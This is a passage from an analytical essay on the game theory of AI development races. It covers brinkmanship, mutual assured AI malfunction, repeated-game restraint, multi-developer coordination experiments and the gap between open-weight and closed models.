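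If A says only that it *may* race, it admits that it still has a choice, and B can expect it to back down. The risk works as a threat only if the outcome is partly outside A's control. In a Cold War crisis, for example, a false alarm or an officer's panic might have started a war that neither government wanted.

Schelling gives the example of a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and tells the hitchhiker to throw the gun out of the window. At that speed they might crash anyway, so he doesn't have to convince the hitchhiker that he would crash on purpose. The risk begins as soon as he makes the threat, and they could both die before the hitchhiker has time to obey. The method works only if the danger rises gradually with speed. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to skid off the road at sixty, no speed would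 be frightening but still worth risking.

This is brinkmanship, which Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *We haven't got but one more day*, describe as "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". They model the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a game of chicken played over time. President Kennedy rejected an immediate air strike on the Soviet missiles and began with a naval blockade, which was less likely to lead straight to war but let the danger build. Neither side's forces were as cautious as their leaders would have liked. On the most tense day, forces in Cuba shot down an American spy plane. The Soviet leadership had decided before Kennedy announced the blockade that it would not let the crisis lead to war, but the Americans didn't know this and were preparing to attack within days.

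Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. Kennedy had also privately offered to remove American missiles from Turkey. So even the standard example of brinkmanship ended with concessions from both sides.

Brinkmanship means raising a shared risk so that the other side will give way. A developer that races because it wants to win is not doing this, even if it is taking a terrible risk. A state would come closest if it let AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight and told its rival that it might not be able to stop them. When a driver speeds dangerously to make an armed hitchhiker throw away his gun, the hitchhiker can end the danger by complying, because the driver will then slow down. But if the state had lost control of its AI, its rival could not make anyone safer by giving way, and so would have little reason to.

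### Deterrence by sabotage

A state might also threaten to stop its rival's project instead of speeding up its own. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed such a strategy with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Rivals would therefore disable the project before either could happen, and a state that expected this would not bid for dominance.

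The three authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would begin with limited, covert interference and escalate towards open attack only if the rival carried on. They would also discuss what they considered unacceptable and develop ways to inspect each other's projects. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the strategy against its critics.

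MAIM can be seen as a penalty for racing. Suppose racing alone is worth 7, mutual restraint is worth 6, and a state whose project is disabled by sabotage gets 5 because it has wasted its investment. Racing alone then has a lower expected value than restraint if sabotage works more than half the time.

But the penalty may be too small. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from Rand, object that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts voluntarily or suffers an attack. If both outcomes are worth 6, a state risks nothing by racing, however reliable the sabotage is. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend resources protecting its project and might choose less alarming methods of development.

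Sabotage may also only delay a project. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that in exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other and kept developing AI, but more slowly. Neither sabotage nor even military strikes had halted development in any exercise the author had seen. If delay is not enough to deter a state, its rival has to threaten wider harm, which could lead to war.

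At this point the strategy starts to look like chicken. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the threatened state. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. The second is that China therefore attacks American AI development seriously enough to delay it by at least six months. The third is that the United States then backs down because it doesn't want to risk a third world war. Delaney gives these claims probabilities of 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the earlier ones are true, so the probability of all three is about 25 percent.

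China might be the one to back down, though. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that a 2018 American policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If both governments rank war last, each has reason to convince the other that it won't yield, as in chicken. If China would rather risk war than be dominated, it doesn't need to bluff, and its threat works as a penalty. Hendrycks and Khoja seem to mean the second case, since they describe MAIM as pre-emption and argue that it doesn't depend on a promise to retaliate.

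### What the critics say

The first problem is that states could easily misjudge each other's progress, as Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, conclude that it was close to superintelligence, and attack. It might also miss a real breakthrough, because a better algorithm is harder to see than a new data centre. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing power than they expected. If each side fears that the other is about to attack, both have a reason to attack first.

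Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which would make states suspicious with or without MAIM. They want inspections to supplement spying, and think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat that is supposed to secure them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can start with their existing spying and sabotage abilities and build up to inspections. This is possible, but the strategy would at first have to work with the poor information that worries Arnold.

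The second problem is where to draw the line. Nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, because everyone can tell when a nuclear attack has begun. AI development can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a line at "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems carry out AI research without people. They expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. MIRI worries that it could go faster, and that waiting until then leaves little room for mistakes. It suggests deterring earlier steps, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. These are easier for others to monitor, but drawing the line there would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI for a time.

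Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line can be vague. American generals have not specified exactly which cyberattacks might bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a state might not notice that its rival had automated most of its research, while a blackout would be hard to miss. Schelling's argument also shows a limit to vagueness, because the threats he describes work when even the state making them cannot be sure what will happen. If the only uncertainty is whether the state will *choose* to act, its rival may bet that it won't.

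The third problem is escalation. Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia. Mazarr, one of those colleagues, argues in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Each superpower was deterred from striking first because it knew the other could still retaliate, whereas under MAIM states must be ready to strike first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if AI projects became well protected against covert sabotage, only open attacks would be left, and a mistaken attack on a data centre could lead to nuclear war.

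Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rational states would be driven to escalate anyway if nobody cooperated, and that agreed steps would at least give them time to back down. They may be right that the critics blame MAIM for some dangers that any race would create, but this doesn't show that MAIM would make war less likely overall. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine whether the risk of nuclear escalation would be higher under a race or under deterrence.

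### Why bluffing destroys reassurance

A developer's expectations about its rival have opposite effects in chicken and the stag hunt. The table below compares this section's chicken payoffs with those of the earlier stag hunt, in which mutual restraint was worth 6, racing alone 5, mutual racing 2 and restraining alone 1.

| Chance that the rival will hold back | Chicken: restrain | Chicken: race | Stag hunt: restrain | Stag hunt: race |
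|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 5.4 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| 20 percent | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

In chicken, a developer should race if it expects its rival to hold back, and hold back if it expects its rival to race. In a stag hunt, it should do whatever it expects its rival to do. So a public pledge to win at any cost, if the rival believes it, makes the rival hold back in chicken but race in a stag hunt.

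The same conflict appears in advice to governments about protecting data centres. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make those projects hard to destroy so that neither is tempted to strike first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also aims to deter conflict by making AI systems and infrastructure more resilient. But Hendrycks and Khoja would regard a state that hardened its project and refused to negotiate as belligerent. A government that hardened its data centres to feel safe enough for restraint could therefore look to other states as if it were preparing to race.

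A developer may not know whether its rival is playing chicken or a stag hunt. If it offers reassurance in chicken, its rival may race alone, leaving the developer with 3. If it bluffs in a stag hunt, its rival may race in self-defence. If the developer then races too, it gets 2, even if it never meant the threat. The developer loses a similar amount either way, but the second mistake results in two racers instead of one.

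## Restraint when the choice is made again and again

The games so far give each developer a single choice. Real developers choose again with every new model, and each can base its next choice on what its rival did last time. This can make restraint self-enforcing even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that races now can expect its rival to race next time.

### Punishing racing with racing

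When the earlier prisoner's dilemma is repeated, the developers receive its payoffs in every round: 7 for racing alone, 6 for mutual restraint, 4.5 for mutual racing and 3 for restraining alone. A developer following the grim trigger strategy restrains until either developer races, then races in every later round.

If there is always an 80 percent chance of another round, the game lasts five rounds on average. Two developers who keep restraining can each expect 5 × 6 = 30. A developer that races in the first round gets 7, followed by 4.5 in each of the four further rounds it can expect, or 25 in total. If the chance of another round is only 20 percent, the game lasts 1.25 rounds on average, and racing brings about 8.1 compared with 7.5 for restraint. Restraint is the best reply to grim trigger if the chance of another round is at least:

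(T − R) / (T − P)

The threshold here is 1/2.5, or 40 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that impatience has the same effect as a chance that the game will end. A developer that sees an 80 percent chance of another round, but values a payoff in that round half as much as one now, is exactly at the threshold.

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem, because many of them knew it before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a strong version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. When two sufficiently patient players repeat a game without end, any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player more than the lowest payoff the other can force on it.

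The theorem shows that restraint is possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing in every round is also an equilibrium. In the example with five expected rounds, a developer that uses grim trigger against a rival that always races gets 3 once and then 4.5 four times, or 21, while two that always race get 22.5 each. Two that use grim trigger get 30 each, and one that always races against grim trigger gets 25. These payoffs make the choice between the two strategies a stag hunt, with a trust threshold of 1.5/6.5, or 23 percent. Repetition can remove the need for an outside enforcer, but each developer still needs some trust in the other.

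False reports of racing are especially dangerous under grim trigger, because the punishment never ends. A milder punishment may be enough to deter cheating. With an 80 percent chance of another round, a single round of mutual racing lowers a cheater's payoff by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 on average, more than the 1 it gained by cheating.

In chicken, a threat to race forever isn't credible on its own, just as a threat to race once isn't. In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution, the players punish a cheater for a limited time, and also punish anyone who fails to carry out the punishment.

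### When someone might win

Cooperation can break down if both players know which round will be the last. Nobody can punish racing in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, so both players race. They then have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. People rarely behave this way; according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, they play long games of known length much like games of unknown length until the last few rounds. In a stag hunt, a known last round doesn't undermine restraint, because mutual restraint is an equilibrium even without the threat of punishment.

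AI developers don't know when their race will end, but one of them might end it by winning. Once a developer has an unbeatable lead, a rival cannot punish it by racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) builds this problem into a game in which two governments each choose to pause or secretly advance. If one breaks out before the other can detect it and respond, the outcome is final and no punishment follows.

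Abraham and colleagues take a middle course in the repeated version of their model. In each round, there is a fixed probability k that one of two countries develops AGI. If one does, the game ends with the payoffs of their one-shot model, in which G is the gain from speed and c is the expected cost of disaster if anyone races. Otherwise, each country collects an interim return, such as revenue from less capable AI, and the game continues. This return is yR under mutual restraint, yT for racing alone and yP under mutual racing. On average, countries collect interim returns for (1 − k)/k rounds before AGI arrives, which is nine rounds if k is 10 percent.

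In the simpler version, each country picks a pace at the start and keeps to it. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if:

G − c < (yR − yT) × (1 − k)/k

The left side is what a country gains by racing alone once AGI arrives, and the right side is what it gives up in interim returns until then. If G is 2 and c is 1, the values that made the one-shot game a prisoner's dilemma, and k is 10 percent, restraint has to yield at least 0.11 more per round than racing alone. It could do so if racing used up more money than it earned. But if racing brings better products to market sooner, yT is higher than yR, and the interim returns make restraint harder. Neither country can punish the other in this version, so repetition only adds a second set of payoffs.

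If both countries use grim trigger, mutual restraint is an equilibrium if:

c + (yR − yP) × (1 − k)/k > kG + (1 − k)(yT − yP)

The right side is what a country gains in the one round it races alone. It gets the gain from speed only if AGI arrives in that round, and otherwise it gets some extra interim return. The left side is what it loses by starting a race that lasts until AGI arrives. It takes on the danger of disaster and gets the interim returns of mutual racing instead of those of mutual restraint.

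If we ignore interim returns, restraint now requires only that c be greater than kG, rather than greater than G as in the one-shot game. With G = 2 and c = 1, two countries that would race if they chose only once can restrain themselves if k is below 50 percent.

A round in this model is the time a country needs to notice that its rival is racing and respond. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any month. If the country takes six months to respond, AGI has a 47 percent chance of arriving before the rival faces any punishment, which is just low enough for restraint to hold. If it takes a year, the chance is 72 percent, and the threat of punishment is too weak to deter racing.

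Interim returns could easily overturn this. Abraham and colleagues find that when AGI is a long way off, restraint is stable if yR is higher than yP. They don't establish that yR is higher, and faster progress could well bring both countries higher returns in the meantime. With k at 10 percent and yT equal to yP, restraint fails if mutual racing yields just 0.09 more per round than mutual restraint, because the difference adds up over nine rounds. In that case a more distant AGI makes restraint harder, since the countries would give up the extra returns for longer.

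The model may also understate how hard restraint is. In it, a country that races alone for one round gains no head start in the next and doesn't make AGI arrive sooner. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that k might rise as knowledge accumulates. If both countries could foresee when k would pass 50 percent, they would expect to race from then on, which would remove the reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the first. But if they also came to see more danger as AGI approached, and c rose above G, the final rounds would be a stag hunt and restraint could last to the end.

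### Choosing a speed at every moment

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let a head start last. Two firms choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the total of its past progress. Meanwhile a safety threshold, which might stand for the state of alignment research or how well institutions are prepared, advances at a fixed speed v between 0 and 1. (Fudenberg and Koh call this speed g.)

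Disaster cannot strike until the more capable firm passes the threshold. Beyond it, disaster may strike at a rate, called the hazard, that stays the same or rises as the firm moves further past the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause doesn't make firms safe immediately, because the systems they have already built remain dangerous until safety catches up.

Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits by α, each unit of its rival's capability lowers them by a smaller amount, β, and there is no final prize.

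Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans. Under the racing plan, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing plan, two firms that are level at the safety threshold advance together at speed v. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are too far above it, they keep racing because they would lose too much by waiting. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader chooses whether and when to wait for it.

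Which plans are equilibria depends on the effective hazard. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, the effective hazard is equal to it. If the hazard rises with distance, the effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth the same to the firms.

- Below (1 − v)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − v)(α − β) and (1 − v)α, both plans are equilibria.
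- Above (1 − v)α, the pacing plan is an equilibrium and the racing plan is not.

A racing firm advances 1 − v faster than a pacing one, so the lower boundary is the extra profit growth that two firms get by racing together. A firm that speeds up alone raises its own profit growth by (1 − v)α. If the hazard is higher than (1 − v)α, a firm that is ahead at the threshold would do better to pace for a while, even against a rival that always races.

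Fudenberg and Koh don't match these regions to the one-shot games, but the payoffs in their model allow a comparison. Suppose two firms start level at the threshold, and each must choose a speed, 1 or v, and keep it forever. The table uses a constant hazard, α = 2, β = 1, v = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. Payoffs are in units of a firm's initial profit.

| Hazard | T | R | P | S | Game if speeds are fixed | Equilibrium plans if firms can respond |
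|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 | Deadlock | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 | Stag hunt | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.9, firms with fixed speeds are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they can respond to each other's speed, pacing becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that speeds up soon faces a racing rival and cannot keep earning T. Fudenberg and Koh prove this for a wider range of profit functions. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − v)α, grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both firms would always prefer that both pace than that both race.

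At a hazard of 1.2, the game with fixed speeds still has a racing equilibrium, but the racing plan fails because Fudenberg and Koh require a plan to be each firm's best choice from every position, including those where one firm is ahead. Racing is not the best choice for a leader at the threshold, because it can keep both firms safe by pacing until its rival catches up. When the firms are level, neither can do this alone.

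When both plans are equilibria, one firm may not be able to bring about pacing by slowing down alone. In one example, the leader is at the threshold and its rival is half as capable. If the rival will race no matter what, the leader expects 0.340 from pacing until the rival catches up and 0.345 from racing at once, so it races. If the rival is following the pacing plan, the leader's slowdown leads both firms to a safe pace.

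### Faster safety, patience and hidden progress

A higher hazard favours pacing, and so does faster safety progress, because firms then give up less growth by keeping pace with it. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard rises with distance, since patient firms care more about the greater dangers later in a race. With a constant hazard, patience doesn't affect the boundaries between the regions.

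Safety progress may not be enough to rule out a race. If risk rises in proportion to distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm, because the firm pulls ahead of safety so slowly that the danger stays low for a long time. If the hazard is instead a constant 0.9 at any distance above the threshold, and α = 2, racing stops being an equilibrium once safety advances at more than 55 percent of full speed.

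Firms may also hide their progress. In another version of the model, a firm's new capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only when it deploys them, after a fixed lag. A firm can race in secret during the lag and build a lead that its rival can never close. For hazards in the middle region, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers in the table, the longest workable lag is about 0.61 units of time when the hazard is 0.9, but only 0.09 when it is 0.6. Firms that see only moderate danger therefore need to learn of each other's internal progress much sooner. At higher hazards, pacing can be an equilibrium with any lag, though joint racing is always an equilibrium too when there is a lag.

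In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can never restart once they stop, and that learn of a rival's stop only after a random delay. Once the technology is dangerous enough, a firm that sees its rival stop wants to stop too, so either firm can end the race by stopping first, and restraint doesn't depend on punishment. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing forever can be an equilibrium, even though it ends in certain disaster. If they learn of it fast enough, then under some conditions on profits and risk they always stop eventually. They then stop later than they would with instant news, but the gap narrows as the delay shrinks.

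Faster news of a rival's actions can make restraint harder when each firm suspects that the other might never stop. If news is slow, both firms may be willing to stop at the same moment. If news is somewhat faster, each may prefer to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Even faster news can solve the problem, because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow almost at once.

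### What the models leave out

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* probably reaches optimistic results mainly because no firm can win outright. A firm's lead can last for ever, but its rival can always respond by racing. A firm that could gain control of the market or disable its rival's project might escape this punishment, as in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The model therefore fits companies competing to sell gradually improving products better than states that expect superintelligence to settle the contest between them.

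In the model, safety also advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, but developers do much of the safety research themselves. If holding back slowed that research, as some opponents of a slowdown argue it would, pacing would be less attractive. At a constant hazard of 0.6, with the other numbers from the table, racing together is worth 0.38 and pacing is worth 0.40. If safety advanced at 0.3 instead of 0.5 while the firms paced, pacing would be worth only 0.37 and both firms would prefer to race. But a slowdown could also speed up safety work by freeing researchers and computing power for it. Since each firm would benefit from the other's safety research, each might leave the other to pay for it.

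Both firms also know exactly where the safety threshold is. Real developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are, so one might think it was keeping a safe pace while its rival saw it as racing. Under grim trigger, that disagreement alone could start a race.

The firms in the model care only about profit, so a disaster matters to them only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else. Their case for restraint is stronger because it doesn't rely on goodwill. But some other motives work against restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might apply to the United States and China, yet a government that valued dominance for its own sake would gain more from a lead than the model assumes. A company convinced that its rival would misuse AI might also refuse to let that rival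 catch up.

Finally, the model has only two firms. If a third kept racing, it would push the frontier past the safety threshold even if the other two held back, and they would lose profits to it without becoming any safer.

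## More than two developers

By late 2026, several companies in the United States and China were building advanced AI, and an agreement between two developers may not hold if a third keeps racing. Adding players can make restraint harder in all three games, though for different reasons.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer free-rides on the rest. Suppose there are ten developers, and each one that races gains 2 from speed but causes an expected harm of 1 to each of the ten, including itself. Racing leaves it 1 better off whatever the others do, and harms the other nine by 9 in total. If all ten race, nobody gets ahead and each suffers a harm of 10. If there were only two developers and both raced, each would suffer a harm of 2. Punishment is also harder to target in a larger group, because a developer that races to punish one cheater also harms the eight that kept their promise.

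In chicken, each developer hopes that another will yield. In a simple version, only one of them needs to hold back. A developer that yields gets a payoff of 3, and one that races gets 7 if anyone else yields and 2 if nobody does. If every developer yields with the same equilibrium probability, the chance that nobody yields is 64 percent with two developers and 77 percent with six.

### Trusting everyone at once

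A stag hunt is hardest when everyone has to restrain, because each developer then needs to trust all the others at once. With n developers and a trust threshold of q, the chance that all n − 1 rivals hold back must be at least q. If the rivals decide independently, each of them must hold back with a probability of at least:

q^(1/(n − 1))

The table shows how reliable each rival has to be when q is 50 percent. The last two columns show how much lower this requirement is if restraint is still worthwhile when one or two rivals race.

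| Developers | No rival may race | One may race | Two may race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 percent | – | – |
| 6 | 87 percent | 69 percent | 50 percent |
| 10 | 93 percent | 82 percent | 71 percent |

Developers who read the same research may well hold back together or race together, in which case they need less trust than this. If they always made the same choice, 50 percent trust would be enough for any number of developers.

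A new problem can also arise when safety requires only some of the developers to hold back. If restraint by any four of six keeps everyone safe, a fifth that holds back gives up speed without making anyone safer. Each developer would therefore like to be one of the two that race, which makes this a form of chicken. The problem doesn't arise if racing endangers the developer that does it even when nobody else races, because then no developer wants to race.

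Restraint also depends on whether one defector is enough to create the full risk of disaster. If it is, the others add no danger by joining in, so one defection gives them all a reason to race. Suppose instead that each racer independently has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster in which everyone loses 30, and that racing gains a developer 2. A developer racing alone takes on an expected loss of 3, so it does better to hold back. If four others are already racing, a fifth adds only 6.6 percentage points of risk, because the others may cause the disaster anyway. Its expected loss from joining is just under 2, so it does slightly better to race.

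With these numbers, up to four developers are in a harmony game, since each would hold back even if all the others raced. Five or more are in a stag hunt, because mutual racing becomes a second equilibrium. But they need much less trust than in the first column of the table: each rival has to be only 22 percent likely to hold back with six developers, and 56 percent with ten.

### How the number of teams affects safety

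Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built what was probably the first formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team picks a level of precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety), rather than choosing between two actions. A team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

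A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. Here e measures enmity, from e = 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to e = 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The chances of disaster below come from the paper's formulas with µ = 1, meaning that a team gains as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

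| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80 percent | 83 percent | 83 percent |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0 percent | 56 percent | 42 percent |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60 percent | 72 percent | 67 percent |

In the top left case, the two teams each choose precautions of 0.5 and expect a payoff of 0.25. Both would expect 0.5 if they took full precautions, but either could then gain by cutting its own, much as in a prisoner's dilemma. If µ is 2, so that capability matters more, the two teams take full precautions without any agreement. If three more teams join them, the teams again take less than full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

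A team that cuts its precautions slightly raises its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut makes the team worse off only if it would have won anyway, which is less likely with more rivals.

However, extra teams make disaster less likely if each team knows only its own capability and µ is large enough. The teams that take risks are then the weak ones, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

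Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that the race is always safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everybody's depends on the conditions. Public knowledge can be the more dangerous because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. For the two teams in the table, public knowledge is safer when e = 0.5, but it raises their risk from 33 to 42 percent when µ = 2 and e = 1.

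This complicates the case for verification. In a stag hunt, knowing that its rival is holding back reassures a developer, while knowing how capable the rival is does not, but inspectors could hardly check for restraint without learning about capability. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need. The teams in their model cannot make agreements or respond to each other over time, so the model is better for describing what happens without a pact than for judging whether a pact would last.

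### Experiments on group size

The economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested a stag hunt with many players in 1990. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7 and was paid according to that number and the lowest number anyone chose. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30. A player who chose 1 earned $0.70 whatever the others did, while one who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10.

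If we consider only the choices 7 and 1, the trust threshold is exactly 50 percent, so in a group of 14 to 16 each other member must be about 95 percent reliable.

Seven groups of that size played for money. Weber reports in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* that the lowest choice in every group was always 1 after the third round. Of 14 pairs that stayed together, 12 reached the best outcome. In Weber's combined results from several similar experiments, 86 percent of pairs had a lowest choice of 7 by the fifth round, but only 18 percent of groups of three did. None of the groups of six or more did, and in most of them somebody was choosing 1.

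Van Huyck and his colleagues then removed the penalty for choosing a higher number than the others. *When and Why?*, a survey of such experiments by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), reports that most of these large groups quickly reached the best outcome, but that this success did not keep them cooperating once the penalty returned.

Weber had more success by starting small. Five groups that began with twelve people all ended up with a lowest choice of 1. He grew nine other groups from pairs, adding people who had seen all the earlier results. Three of the nine kept a lowest choice of 7 as they grew to twelve members, and two more stayed at 3 or above for at least two rounds at full size. In three further groups, the newcomers hadn't seen the earlier results, and the lowest choice had fallen to 1 by the time each group reached eight members.

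A pact between two or three AI developers might grow in the same way if later members could see that the first ones had kept to it. But Weber's newcomers couldn't affect the result until they joined, whereas an AI developer outside a pact can race while the members wait for it to join.

Devetag and Ortmann think researchers have overemphasized these failures. They point to later experiments in which groups did much better when players could send messages, saw what everyone had chosen or had more rounds to experiment. They conclude that failure to coordinate is probably the exception in real life. Heads of AI companies can talk to each other, but Weber cites experiments in which large groups still had difficulty coordinating after communicating.

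Even groups of ten may not show how larger groups behave. *Ten Isn't Large!* (Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment based on a bank run, in which depositors do best if they all leave their money in the bank. When leaving it there was risky enough, groups larger than ten always settled on the worse outcome, while groups of ten did not always do so. A handful of leading laboratories might therefore manage an agreement that would fail if dozens of companies had to join.

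### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Groups face other obstacles besides the number of players. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students in Magdeburg play a game about avoiding a catastrophe, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and announced how many chips they would buy, but neither was binding.

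Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips. If the other nine players bought 15 each, the tenth could save €5.25 by buying none but would then lose €15, so buying a fair share was the best reply. Eight of these ten groups avoided the catastrophe. In each of the other two, one player bought far fewer chips than promised. All ten groups that knew the threshold but not the exact loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, avoided the catastrophe.

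Other groups knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips. Once a group had 100, each extra chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The lower risk was worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also got the usual €0.05, but the chip cost €1. The group as a whole gained €2 from it, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma. These groups bought 77 chips on average. Catastrophe was certain in nine of the ten groups and 93 percent likely in the other.

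Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated that an expensive chip is worth buying only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. They compared five ranges, with ten groups for each.

| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
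|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98 percent |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80 percent |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55 percent |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46 percent |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18 percent |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. With a range of 20 chips, every group suffered the catastrophe.

AI developers know much less than the students did about where the danger begins. Each developer may take another step if it thinks that step is unlikely to cause disaster, even if they all agree that some step will.

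A large enough loss can sustain cooperation despite the uncertainty, though. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the tolerable range would have been about 158 chips, and full cooperation would have been an equilibrium even with a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200. Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction might therefore hold back even if they are very unsure how capable a system must be to be dangerous. However, a generous student could make up for a selfish one by buying more chips, while developers cannot make up for a racer if one is enough to cross the threshold.

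### Developers outside the agreement

The leading American laboratories might agree to slow down, but in late 2026 no pact between them included the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best open-weight models come from China. If restraint works only when every developer takes part, and one outsider is certain to race, trust among the members makes no difference. So the members need to know how far behind an outsider has to be before they can ignore it.

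Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models vary. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In October the gap in cyber abilities was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

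In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, when all capabilities are known, the leading team takes full precautions if its lead over the second team is at least e, the level of enmity between teams. At maximum enmity, the rival must be too far behind to win even by dropping every precaution. For example, if full precautions delay the leader by six months, a rival that takes none could overtake it from four months behind, but not from nine.

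A slowdown reduces the members' lead over outsiders. If the members work at half speed and an outsider works at full speed, the outsider gains half a month of progress on them every month. An outsider that starts four months behind catches up after 8 months, and one that starts nine months behind catches up after 18. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work, but at half speed the members would need two years to gain one extra year, and both outsiders would have overtaken them by then.

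However, outsiders may also slow down if the leaders do, probably because some of their progress comes from distilling or copying the leaders' models. If an outsider's pace fell to 75 percent, it would take 16 months to close a four-month gap and 36 months to close a nine-month one. The members could then gain their extra year if the gap was nine months, but not if it was four.

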